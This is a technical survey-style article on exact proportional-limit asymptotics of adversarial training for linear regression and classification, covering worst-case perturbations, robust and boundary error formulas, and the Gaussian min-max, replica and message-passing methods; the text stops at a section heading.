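# Exact high-dimensional asymptotics of adversarial training: saddle-point and replica methods

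## Adversarial training and the proportional limit

Adversarial training fits a statistical model to stay accurate when someone tampers with its inputs. Ordinary training picks the parameters that minimize the average loss over the training examples. Adversarial training minimizes the average loss after each example has received the perturbation, within a size limit, that raises its loss the most. Researchers developed the method for neural networks after finding that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. It makes networks more robust but often less accurate on unperturbed inputs. Its effect on accuracy is hard to predict. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) point out in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* that, in earlier experiments with few training examples, adversarial training could beat ordinary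 training even on clean data.

For deep networks, the evidence on such effects is mostly experimental. Linear models on Gaussian data allow an exact calculation when the number of examples $n$ and the input dimension $d$ are both large. The test errors then converge to definite values given by a small system of equations.

### The training objective

Take $n$ training pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with inputs $x_i \in \mathbb{R}^d$, and a linear model that predicts $\langle \theta, x\rangle/\sqrt d$ from a weight vector $\theta$. The factor $1/\sqrt d$ keeps predictions at a stable size as $d$ grows. For regression with squared loss, adversarial training solves

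$$\hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le \varepsilon_t}\Big(y_i - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\langle \theta, x_i+\delta_i\rangle\Big)^2 .$$

In this game, the learner first chooses $\theta$. The attacker, who knows $\theta$ and the label $y_i$, then chooses a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each example separately. The training budget $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest perturbation allowed in training. For a linear model, the inner maximum has a closed form, which leaves an ordinary minimization over $\theta$.

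In binary classification the labels are $\pm1$ and the model predicts the sign of $\langle\theta,x\rangle$. The product $y\langle\theta,x\rangle/\sqrt d$, the margin, is positive when the prediction is right. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, and Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, study objectives of the form

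$$\hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le \varepsilon_t} g\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\,y_i\langle \theta, x_i+\delta_i\rangle\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 ,$$

where $g$ is a convex decreasing function of the margin, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-t})$ or the hinge loss $\max(1-t,0)$. Such a loss stands in for the count of misclassified points, which is not convex and is therefore hard to minimize. The last term, with strength $\lambda$, is a ridge penalty on large weights.

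An $\ell_2$ perturbation of length one can change the prediction substantially, even though it is much smaller than a Gaussian input, whose length is close to $\sqrt d$. The attacker can put the whole perturbation along the direction of $\theta$, which shifts the prediction by $\varepsilon_t\|\theta\|_2/\sqrt d$, the same order of magnitude as the prediction itself. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who can change every coordinate by up to some amount, gains even more from high dimension. Taheri and colleagues therefore limit the change per coordinate to a constant divided by $\sqrt d$, since a limit of larger order would let the attacker overwhelm the prediction.

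### Data from a teacher

To calculate a test error exactly one has to know where the labels come from. The usual device is a teacher, an unknown vector $\theta_0$ that generates them. In the regression model the inputs are independent standard Gaussian vectors, $x_i\sim N(0,I_d)$, and

$$y_i = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\langle\theta_0,x_i\rangle + w_i,\qquad w_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The trained vector $\hat\theta$ is the student. For classification, the teacher's output $\langle\theta_0,x\rangle/\sqrt d$ sets the probability of each label. In the noiseless case, the label is the sign of this output. Taheri and colleagues also treat a Gaussian mixture, in which the label is drawn first and the input then comes from a Gaussian centered at $+\theta_0$ or $-\theta_0$, depending on the label.

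The standard error is the test error on fresh, unperturbed data. In regression this is the expected squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(y-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\langle\hat\theta,x\rangle\Big)^2=\sigma^2+\tfrac1d\|\hat\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is noise that no model could predict, and the second is the excess risk. In classification, the standard error is the probability of predicting the wrong label. The robust error is that probability after each test point receives its worst perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon_g$, the test budget. Tanner and colleagues split the robust error of a classifier into the standard error plus a boundary error, the share of points that the model classifies correctly but that a perturbation within the test budget can push across the decision boundary.

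The training budget $\varepsilon_t$ and the test budget $\varepsilon_g$ can differ. The test budget describes the threat, while the learner is free to choose $\varepsilon_t$, and setting $\varepsilon_t=\varepsilon_g$ is not guaranteed to be best. Javanmard and colleagues trace the trade-off between standard and robust error by fixing $\varepsilon_g$ at 0.5 and varying $\varepsilon_t$. Ordinary training is the case $\varepsilon_t=0$, and the robust error reduces to the standard error when $\varepsilon_g=0$.

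### Two ways to let the sample grow

Textbook asymptotics keep $d$ fixed and let $n$ go to infinity. The number of samples per weight then grows without bound, and the estimate converges. For ordinary least squares, where $\varepsilon_t=0$, the excess risk is approximately $\sigma^2 d/n$, which goes to zero.

In the proportional limit, $n$ and $d$ go to infinity together while the sample ratio $\alpha=n/d$ (many papers write $\delta$) stays fixed. Because the number of examples per unknown does not grow, the student never converges to the teacher, and each coordinate of $\hat\theta$ has a random error that does not shrink. But the excess risk averages the squares of these $d$ errors, so the randomness almost cancels. Two independent training sets of the same size therefore give different weight vectors with nearly the same test error. The difference in test error vanishes as $d$ grows, which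 is called concentration.

Because the limit is a definite number, one can plot it as an exact curve. Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016), in *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, contrast such curves with the "order-wise" bounds common in high-dimensional statistics, which determine the error only up to loose constants. A bound of the form $C\,d/n$ with unknown $C$ cannot show which of two loss functions is better or how strong a penalty should be. Many questions about adversarial training also depend on the constants, such as whether raising $\varepsilon_t$ from $0.1$ to $0.2$ lowers the robust error at $\alpha=2$, and how it changes the standard error.

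Javanmard and colleagues compared their limiting formulas with models they trained by gradient descent at $d=1000$ and found a close match. Taheri and colleagues report tight agreement at $d=200$, averaging over 20 runs. The limit is therefore a usable approximation at modest finite sizes for synthetic data of the assumed kind, though these comparisons do not establish whether real data behave the same way.

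### Least squares without an attacker

The least-squares case is simple enough to work out by hand. Let $X$ be the $n\times d$ matrix whose rows are the inputs, and suppose $\alpha>1$, so that there are more examples than unknowns. Then $\hat\theta-\theta_0=\sqrt d\,(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top w$, and averaging over the noise $w$ gives an excess risk of $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,(X^\top X)^{-1}$. For standard Gaussian inputs the expected value of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is the identity matrix divided by $n-d-1$. Hence

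$$\text{excess risk}\;\approx\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha-1}.$$

At $\alpha=2$ this is $\sigma^2$, so the imperfect fit adds as much error as the noise itself. At $\alpha=1.1$ it is $10\sigma^2$, while the classical approximation $\sigma^2 d/n$ gives about $0.9\sigma^2$. At $\alpha=11$ the two nearly agree ($0.1\sigma^2$ and $0.09\sigma^2$). *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) states the limit under weaker assumptions than Gaussian inputs and notes that for $\alpha>1$ it does not depend on the teacher.

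The divergence at $\alpha=1$ comes from eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ that are close to zero. They appear when $X$ has only slightly more rows than columns, because the data then have only small components along some directions of the input space. Inverting $X^\top X$ amplifies any noise along those directions.

Below $\alpha=1$ there are more unknowns than examples, and infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. A standard choice is the shortest of them, which is also where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero. Write $\rho$ for the limit of $\|\theta_0\|_2^2/d$, the strength of the teacher's signal. Hastie and colleagues prove that the excess risk of the shortest solution tends to

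$$\rho\,(1-\alpha)+\sigma^2\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\qquad(\alpha<1).$$

The first term is bias, which arises because the $n$ training inputs span only a fraction $\alpha$ of the dimensions and the shortest solution misses the part of the teacher outside that span. The second term is variance, which falls as $\alpha$ decreases from one. The table follows from these formulas with $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=5$. Its last two columns are the overlap $m=\langle\theta_0,\hat\theta\rangle/d$ between student and teacher and the squared length $q=\|\hat\theta\|_2^2/d$ of the student.

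| $\alpha=n/d$ | excess risk | overlap $m$ | squared length $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model becomes just flexible enough to reach zero training error; here it is $\alpha=1$. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named the pattern around it double descent. As a model gains parameters, its test error first follows the textbook U-shaped curve, peaks at the threshold, and then falls again. In one experiment, they fitted random Fourier features (a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer) to 10,000 handwritten digits. The classifier had no predictive ability with 10,000 features, but with many more it did better than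 at the bottom of the U. Their explanation is that a richer model class contains smoother functions that still pass through the data, and a rule that prefers small weights finds them. The squared lengths in the table drop similarly once $\alpha$ falls below one. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, liken the threshold to the critical point of a phase transition, marked by the diverging variance of the estimator.

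Plain least squares shows only part of this curve. The model is correctly specified, so there is no bias above the threshold and no initial U. The second descent reaches a minimum of about 3.5 near $\alpha=0.55$, and as $\alpha$ falls further the risk climbs back toward 5, the risk of always predicting zero. So in this model overparametrization never beats plenty of data. With $d$ fixed, going from $\alpha=0.5$ to $0.9$ adds 80% more data but nearly triples the excess risk. The peak also depends on the lack of regularization. Hastie and colleagues show that a well-tuned ridge penalty has lower risk than the shortest solution at every sample ratio, and adversarial training, which penalizes large weights, also alters the peak.

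### Why a few numbers are enough

The quantities $m$ and $q$ are order parameters. The term comes from physics, where it means a single number, such as a magnet's magnetization, that summarizes the state of a very large number of particles. Here, $m$ and $q$ summarize the $d$ weights, which play the role of the particles.

For a fresh Gaussian input, the teacher's output and the student's output are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their variances are $\rho$ and $q$, and their covariance is $m$. Any standard test error of a linear model is an average over this pair (and the label noise), so nothing else about $\hat\theta$ can affect it. In regression the excess risk equals $\rho-2m+q$, which the rows of the table confirm. In classification with a noiseless teacher the standard error is

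$$\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{m}{\sqrt{\rho q}},$$

the angle between student and teacher divided by $\pi$. The robust error brings in one more number, the norm of the weights that measures how far the attacker can shift a prediction. For an $\ell_2$ attacker that is $\sqrt q$ again. Least squares near its threshold is thus fragile as well as inaccurate: at $\alpha=1.1$ the attacker can move the student's predictions about 1.7 times as far as the teacher's. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker requires the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, which $m$ and $q$ do not determine.

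All of this holds for any $d$. The proportional limit is needed to make $m$ and $q$ themselves predictable. Symmetry suggests why they should be when the inputs are isotropic and the attacker is $\ell_2$. Rotating the inputs and the teacher together leaves the training problem unchanged, so the part of $\hat\theta$ orthogonal to $\theta_0$ points in a uniformly random direction, and only its length is informative. Least squares has explicit formulas for $m$ and $q$, but adversarial training generally requires solving saddle-point equations, which are the stationarity conditions of a min-max problem over a few scalars. Javanmard and colleagues need five scalars for regression, and Taheri and colleagues need eight for classification under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Only some of these scalars describe $\hat\theta$ directly; the others are auxiliary variables introduced in the derivation.

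### Where the methods came from

Physicists were the first to study this limit. Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, credits Elizabeth Gardner with the first sharp results of this kind, on the perceptron, the simplest neural classifier. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) traces the teacher-student version to Gardner and Bernard Derrida. They used the replica method, a technique from the theory of disordered magnets that computes the average of a logarithm from averages of integer powers of its argument. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a survey of the physics approach, the related cavity method led to message-passing algorithms for the same models.

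The other line began in probability theory. In 1985 and 1988, Yehoram Gordon published inequalities that compare a min-max problem containing a Gaussian matrix with a much simpler one containing two Gaussian vectors. The comparison alone gives only a lower bound. Mihailo Stojnic had the idea of combining it with convexity, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues built on this to prove the convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT), under which the bound becomes tight. They used it to find the limiting squared error of a broad class of convex regression estimators by solving an optimization problem over four scalars.

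Adversarial training of a linear model is also a convex problem involving a Gaussian matrix, and in February 2020 Javanmard and colleagues applied the theorem to regression with isotropic inputs and $\ell_2$ attacks. Taheri and colleagues analyzed classification later that year, as did Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi in a paper that also covers support vector machines. Tanner and colleagues later used message passing to handle attacks that are stronger in some directions than in others. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) derived saddle-point equations for linear classifiers under attack, and *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studied the exact dynamics of stochastic gradient descent during training rather than the trained model.

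## Solving the attacker's problem and expressing robust error

Gaussian comparison (the approach based on Gordon's inequalities), the replica method and message passing all require a training problem without an attacker. For a linear model, a few lines of algebra remove the attacker. The same algebra, applied to a fresh test point, gives the robust error in terms of the order parameters.

### The worst perturbation of a linear model

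A perturbation $\delta$ changes a linear prediction by a separate term:

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\langle\theta,x+\delta\rangle=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\langle\theta,x\rangle+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\langle\theta,\delta\rangle .$$

The last term does not involve $x$, so the attacker's reach is the same at every input. It depends on the dual norm of the weights,

$$\|\theta\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\langle\theta,\delta\rangle ,$$

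which is the largest effect of a perturbation of unit size. With a training budget $\varepsilon_t$, the attacker can shift the prediction by any amount between $-s$ and $s$, where $s=\varepsilon_t\|\theta\|_*/\sqrt d$.

In classification the loss $g$ decreases with the margin, so the attacker does the most damage by making the margin as small as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_t} g\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\,y\langle\theta,x+\delta\rangle\Big)=g\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\,y\langle\theta,x\rangle-\tfrac{\varepsilon_t}{\sqrt d}\|\theta\|_*\Big).$$

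Taheri and colleagues carry out this reduction for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks and note that it holds for every $\ell_q$ norm with $q\ge1$. Tanner and colleagues do the same for ellipsoidal attacks, in which a positive definite matrix $\Sigma$ sets how far the attacker can move an input in each direction.

| Attack | Constraint on $\delta$ | Worst $\delta$ for label $y$ | Dual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
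| $\ell_2$ | $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$ | $-y\,\varepsilon\,\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ | $\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\lvert\delta_j\rvert\le\varepsilon$ for every $j$ | $-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$ | $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ |
| ellipsoidal | $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\le\varepsilon^2$ | $-y\,\varepsilon\,\Sigma\theta/\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$ | $\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$ |

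The $\ell_2$ row follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the best perturbation is parallel to $\theta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ constraint, the attacker controls each of the $d$ terms in $\langle\theta,\delta\rangle$ separately, and each term is largest in size when its coordinate moves by the full $\varepsilon$. For the ellipsoid, substituting $\delta=\Sigma^{1/2}u$ turns the constraint into $\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon$ and the weights into $\Sigma^{1/2}\theta$, which reduces the problem to the $\ell_2$ case.

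With weights $\theta=(3,4)$ and a budget of 0.1, an $\ell_2$ attacker can change $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ by up to 0.5 and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker by up to 0.7. An ellipsoidal attacker with $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, who can move $x$ twice as far along the first coordinate as along the second, can change it by up to about 0.72. In all three cases, the attacker applies the same perturbation to every example with the same label.

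Squared loss is not monotone, and the attacker's best direction depends on the residual $r=y-\langle\theta,x\rangle/\sqrt d$. The attacker picks a shift $t$ between $-s$ and $s$ to maximize $(r-t)^2$. A convex function on an interval is largest at an endpoint, here the one with the opposite sign to $r$, so that

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_t}\Big(y-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\langle\theta,x+\delta\rangle\Big)^2=\Big(|r|+\tfrac{\varepsilon_t}{\sqrt d}\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2 .$$

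Maximizing a convex function over a $d$-dimensional ball can be hard, but it is easy here because the function depends on $\delta$ only through one number. Javanmard and colleagues derive the same formula for $\ell_2$ attacks from the optimality conditions of the trust-region problem, which minimizes a quadratic function over a ball.

Summing over the training set and expanding the square gives

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n(|r_i|+s)^2=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2+\frac{s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i|+\frac{s^2}{2}.$$

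The first term is the ordinary least-squares objective. For an $\ell_2$ attacker the last term is a ridge penalty, $\varepsilon_t^2\|\theta\|_2^2/(2d)$. The middle term multiplies the size of the weights by the average absolute residual, so it penalizes large weights more heavily when the fit is poor. A model that fits every training point exactly still has a loss of $s^2/2$.

### Why the problem stays convex

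For any fixed perturbation $\delta$, the loss is a convex function of a quantity linear in $\theta$, so it is convex in $\theta$. The adversarial loss is the maximum of these functions over all allowed $\delta$, so it is also convex in $\theta$, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. This holds for any norm and does not depend on the closed form.

The closed forms also show that the robust loss is convex in $\theta$. In classification, the margin minus a norm is concave in $\theta$, and a convex decreasing function $g$ of a concave function is convex. If $g$ increased anywhere, this argument could fail, and the closed form would be wrong because the attacker could sometimes raise the loss by increasing the margin. In regression, $|r|+s$ is a sum of two nonnegative convex functions, and squaring it preserves convexity because the square is convex and increasing on nonnegative numbers.

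The convex Gaussian min-max theorem requires this convexity, and a non-convex objective could also have several minimizers with different errors. Taheri and colleagues point out a second difficulty, which is that the inner maximum no longer has a closed form when the model is not linear in the input. They suggest replacing the loss with a linear approximation around the clean input, which would restore a closed form.

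### How the budget must scale with dimension

The attack's shift $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*/\sqrt d$ must stay of order one, like the clean prediction, so that it neither vanishes nor dominates in the limit.

When the weights are of order one, $\|\theta\|_2$ is of order $\sqrt d$ and $\|\theta\|_1$ is of order $d$, so the $\ell_2$ budget is constant while the $\ell_\infty$ budget shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. Taheri and colleagues use a weight vector of length one and predictions without the factor $1/\sqrt d$. The two changes cancel, so their budgets scale in the same way. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* also uses this scaling.

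Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, treat $\ell_p$ attacks for every $p>1$. The dual of the $\ell_p$ norm is the $\ell_{p^*}$ norm with $1/p+1/p^*=1$, and $\|\theta\|_{p^*}$ is of order $d^{1/p^*}$. The budget must therefore scale as

$$\varepsilon\sim d^{\,1/2-1/p^*}=d^{\,1/p-1/2}.$$

The preprint gives the condition with the ratio inverted, as $\varepsilon\sqrt d/d^{1/p^*}=O(1)$. This appears to be a slip, because for $\ell_\infty$ attacks it would allow changes of order $\sqrt d$ in every coordinate.

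A Gaussian input has an $\ell_p$ length of order $d^{1/p}$ for finite $p$, so the correct budget is about a $1/\sqrt d$ fraction of the input's length. A budget fixed at a percentage of that length grows too large as $d$ increases. For example, if an $\ell_2$ attacker can move each input by 1% of its length, the budget at $d=10^4$ is 1, enough to shift the student's output by one standard deviation. At $d=10^6$ the budget is 10, and the attacker can push almost every input across the decision boundary, because almost none is more than ten standard deviations from it.

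Training breaks down under such an attacker. If the shift exceeds the average margin on the training set for every $\theta$, then, since $g$ is convex, the average loss is at least $g$ evaluated at the average shifted margin, which is at least $g(0)$. The all-zero weight vector attains $g(0)$, so no other weight vector has a lower loss. If the budget instead shrinks faster than the correct rate, the attack has no effect in the limit and the problem reduces to ordinary training.

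### Robust error in regression

At test time the attacker faces the trained weights $\hat\theta$ with budget $\varepsilon_g$. The residual on a fresh Gaussian input is itself Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance is the standard risk

$$R^2=\sigma^2+\rho-2m+q .$$

An $\ell_2$ attacker raises the absolute residual by $\varepsilon_g\sqrt q$. The robust error is the mean of $(|r|+\varepsilon_g\sqrt q)^2$, and the mean absolute value of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$ is $R\sqrt{2/\pi}$. This gives the formula of Javanmard and colleagues:

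$$\text{robust error}=R^2+\varepsilon_g^2\,q+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon_g\sqrt q\,R .$$

For other norms, $\|\hat\theta\|_*/\sqrt d$ replaces $\sqrt q$.

The least-squares example with $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=5$ shows that an attacker can reverse the ranking of two models. At $\alpha=2$ the trained model has $R^2=2$ and $q=6$, while a model that always predicts zero has $R^2=6$ and $q=0$. The trained model's clean error is therefore a third of the zero predictor's. Against an attacker with $\varepsilon_g=0.5$, the trained model's robust error is about 6.3, while the zero predictor's error stays at 6 because its prediction doesn't depend on the input. With more data, at $\alpha=11$, the robust error of least squares falls to about 4.3. Near the interpolation threshold, at $\alpha=1.1$, it is about 25, since $R^2$ and $q$ are both large there and the cross term multiplies their square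 roots.

### Robust error in classification

A classifier labels a test point correctly under every allowed perturbation exactly when the point's margin exceeds $\varepsilon_g\|\hat\theta\|_*/\sqrt d$. Points with a margin below zero count toward the standard error, and those with a margin between zero and this threshold count toward the boundary error.

It is convenient to measure the student's output in units of its standard deviation $\sqrt q$. Call the result $\nu$, a standard Gaussian variable. In the same units the attacker's reach is

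$$\kappa=\frac{\varepsilon_g\|\hat\theta\|_*}{\sqrt{d\,q}} ,$$

the scaled attack. For an $\ell_2$ attacker this is just $\varepsilon_g$. The length of the student cancels, as it should, because doubling all the weights does not move the decision boundary. In regression the length matters, since it changes the predictions themselves.

The cosine of the angle between the teacher and student weight vectors is $c=m/\sqrt{\rho q}$. When the labels are noiseless, the standard error is the probability that the teacher's and student's outputs have different signs. Only the input's component in the plane of the two vectors affects these signs, and its direction is uniformly random. The signs differ when this component falls in either of two opposite wedges, each of angle $\arccos(c)$, so the standard error is $\arccos(c)/\pi$, as in the earlier formula.

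For the boundary error, hold $\nu$ fixed. The teacher's output, divided by $\sqrt\rho$, is then Gaussian with mean $c\nu$ and variance $1-c^2$. It has the same sign as $\nu$ with probability $\Phi\big(c|\nu|/\sqrt{1-c^2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. Integrating over the points within reach, with density $\phi$, gives

$$\text{boundary error}=2\int_0^{\kappa}\phi(\nu)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\nu}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right)d\nu .$$

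Tanner et al. and Vilucchio et al. write the same integral with the complementary error function. They also allow label noise by adding Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$ to the teacher's output before taking its sign. Both formulas still hold with $\rho+\tau^2$ in place of $\rho$ in the cosine. When $\tau^2=\rho$, the effective cosine cannot exceed $1/\sqrt2$, so no student has a standard error below 25%.

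As an example, take noiseless labels, a cosine of 0.8 and a scaled attack of 0.3. The standard error is $\arccos(0.8)/\pi\approx0.205$. In the integral, $c/\sqrt{1-c^2}=4/3$, and numerical integration gives a boundary error of about 0.136. The robust error is their sum, about 0.341. The same calculation for other cosines, with the attack still at 0.3, gives the following values.

| Cosine | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
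|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.118 | 0.618 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.126 | 0.459 |
| 0.8 | 0.205 | 0.136 | 0.341 |
| 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.290 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

A student identical to the teacher still has a robust error of 23.6%, because the definition compares the prediction with the original label even when the perturbation moves the point across the teacher's boundary. Attacks that must preserve the true label need a different formula.

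### Alignment, boundary error and the trade-off

Boundary error rises with the cosine because the share of points within the attacker's reach stays the same as the cosine changes. With $\kappa=0.3$, this band around the student's boundary holds 23.6% of the inputs. At a cosine of 0.8, the student classifies 13.6% of all inputs correctly within the band and 9.9% wrongly. A better-aligned student gets more of these points right, which moves them from the standard error to the boundary error, but they count toward the robust error in both cases.

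Tanner and colleagues correctly state that a higher cosine lowers the standard error and raises the boundary error. In a remark in their 2024 preprint, Vilucchio and colleagues mistakenly reverse both effects, which contradicts the formulas in their own theorem.

The robust error is the share of points in the band plus the share that lie outside it and are misclassified. If $\kappa$ is fixed, better alignment leaves the first part unchanged and reduces the second, so the robust error falls, as in the last column of the table. The opposite movements therefore do not by themselves create a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For $\ell_2$ attacks on isotropic inputs, $\kappa$ is fixed, and Taheri and colleagues conclude that the training budget with the best alignment also gives the lowest robust error.

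Lowering the standard error and lowering the robust error can conflict when $\kappa$ depends on the student's direction. For ellipsoidal attacks on isotropic inputs, $\kappa=\varepsilon_g\sqrt{\hat\theta^\top\Sigma\hat\theta}/\|\hat\theta\|_2$, which is small if the student relies on directions where the attacker is weak. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a limit of $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt d$ per coordinate, $\kappa$ is $\varepsilon_0$ times the ratio of the mean absolute weight to the root-mean-square weight. This ratio is 1 when all weights have the same magnitude, about 0.8 for Gaussian weights, and 0.2 when only 4% of the weights are nonzero and those have equal magnitude. Turning away from the teacher can then reduce the robust error. A student with cosine 0.75 and $\kappa=0.1$ has a standard error of 0.230 and a robust error of 0.272, so it is less accurate but more robust than the student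 with cosine 0.8 and $\kappa=0.3$.

The rise of boundary error with alignment also depends on the inputs not clustering by class. In the Gaussian mixture with isotropic noise of unit variance and class centers at distance one from the origin, the margin divided by the length of the weights is Gaussian with mean $c$ and variance one. The robust error under an $\ell_2$ attack is therefore $\Phi(\varepsilon_g-c)$. With $\varepsilon_g=0.3$, raising the cosine $c$ from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the standard error from 0.212 to 0.184 and the boundary error from 0.097 to 0.090. The boundary error falls because better alignment moves both classes away from the decision boundary, leaving fewer points within the attacker's reach.

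## Message passing, proof and numerical solution

Gaussian comparison and the replica method predict properties of the trained weights without computing the weights. Message passing starts from an algorithm that trains the model on data. In high dimension, a recursion over a few scalars predicts the algorithm's progress, and the recursion's fixed-point equations are the saddle-point equations.

### The iteration and its correction term

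Generalized approximate message passing (GAMP) minimizes a sum of losses $\ell_i(z_i)$, where $z_i=\langle\theta,x_i\rangle/\sqrt d$ is the prediction for example $i$, plus a penalty $r(\theta)$ on the weights. Each round first computes a corrected prediction for every example and then lowers its loss, at a quadratic cost for moving away from that prediction:

$$\omega^t=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}X\theta^t-V^t f^{t-1},\qquad z_i^t=\arg\min_z\Big[\frac{(z-\omega_i^t)^2}{2V^t}+\ell_i(z)\Big],\qquad f_i^t=\frac{z_i^t-\omega_i^t}{V^t}.$$

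The map from $\omega_i$ to $z_i$ is the proximal operator of the loss, and $f_i$ measures how strongly example $i$ pulls on the model. The second half of the round passes these pulls back to the weights:

$$h^t=\theta^t+\frac{1}{\hat V^t\sqrt d}X^\top f^t,\qquad \theta^{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\Big[\frac{\hat V^t}{2}\|\theta-h^t\|_2^2+r(\theta)\Big].$$

Here $\hat V^t=-\frac1d\sum_i\partial f_i^t/\partial\omega_i^t$. The next $V$ is the average derivative of the new weights with respect to $h^t$, divided by $\hat V^t$.

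The subtracted term $V^tf^{t-1}$ is the Onsager correction. Training on example $i$ shifted the model's prediction for $x_i$ by about $V^tf_i^{t-1}$. Subtracting this shift leaves roughly the prediction the model would make if it had never trained on that example. Proximal gradient descent, the standard method for such problems, lacks this term. Malik and Hassibi (2026), in *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem*, explain that the correction cancels the correlation between the current iterate and the data matrix. The input to the weight update then behaves like the true signal plus independent Gaussian noise.

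### State evolution

Because of the correction, $\omega_i^t$ and the teacher's output $z_0$ are jointly Gaussian in the limit, with variances $q$ and $\rho$ and covariance $m$. Each coordinate of $\hat V h^t$ behaves like $\hat m\,\theta_{0,j}+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi_j$, where $\xi_j$ is standard Gaussian noise. State evolution is the resulting recursion for these scalars. For isotropic inputs, it computes

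$$\hat q=\alpha\,\mathbb E[f^2],\qquad \hat V=-\alpha\,\mathbb E[\partial_\omega f],\qquad \hat m=\alpha\,\frac{\mathbb E\big[f\,(z_0-\tfrac mq\omega)\big]}{\rho-m^2/q}$$

from the loss. With a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$, it then updates

$$V=\frac{1}{\lambda+\hat V},\qquad m=\frac{\hat m\rho}{\lambda+\hat V},\qquad q=\frac{\hat m^2\rho+\hat q}{(\lambda+\hat V)^2}.$$

For ordinary least squares, the recursion reduces to $R_{t+1}^2=\sigma^2+R_t^2/\alpha$, where $R_t^2$ is the standard risk after $t$ rounds. With $\sigma^2=1$, $\rho=5$ and $\alpha=2$, starting from zero weights, the risk falls from 6 to 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25, converging to 2. This limit is the noise variance $\sigma^2=1$ plus the excess risk $\sigma^2/(\alpha-1)=1$ found earlier. If $\alpha<1$, each round multiplies the previous risk by $1/\alpha>1$, so the recursion diverges.

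The proofs of state evolution use Erwin Bolthausen's conditioning technique. As *Generalized Approximate Message-Passing for Compressed Sensing with Sublinear Sparsity* (2024) describes it, the technique finds the distribution of the data matrix given all earlier iterates, and the Onsager term cancels their unwanted influence. *Graph-based Approximate Message Passing Iterations* (2021) assumes a Gaussian matrix, a starting point of stable size, and pseudo-Lipschitz update functions, whose slopes can grow only at a limited rate.

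The method also applies to problems other than training by loss minimization. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) replaces GAMP's proximal operators with conditional expectations to study the best estimate any method could achieve. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) applies GAMP both to that problem and to convex training problems.

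### Fixing the attack strength

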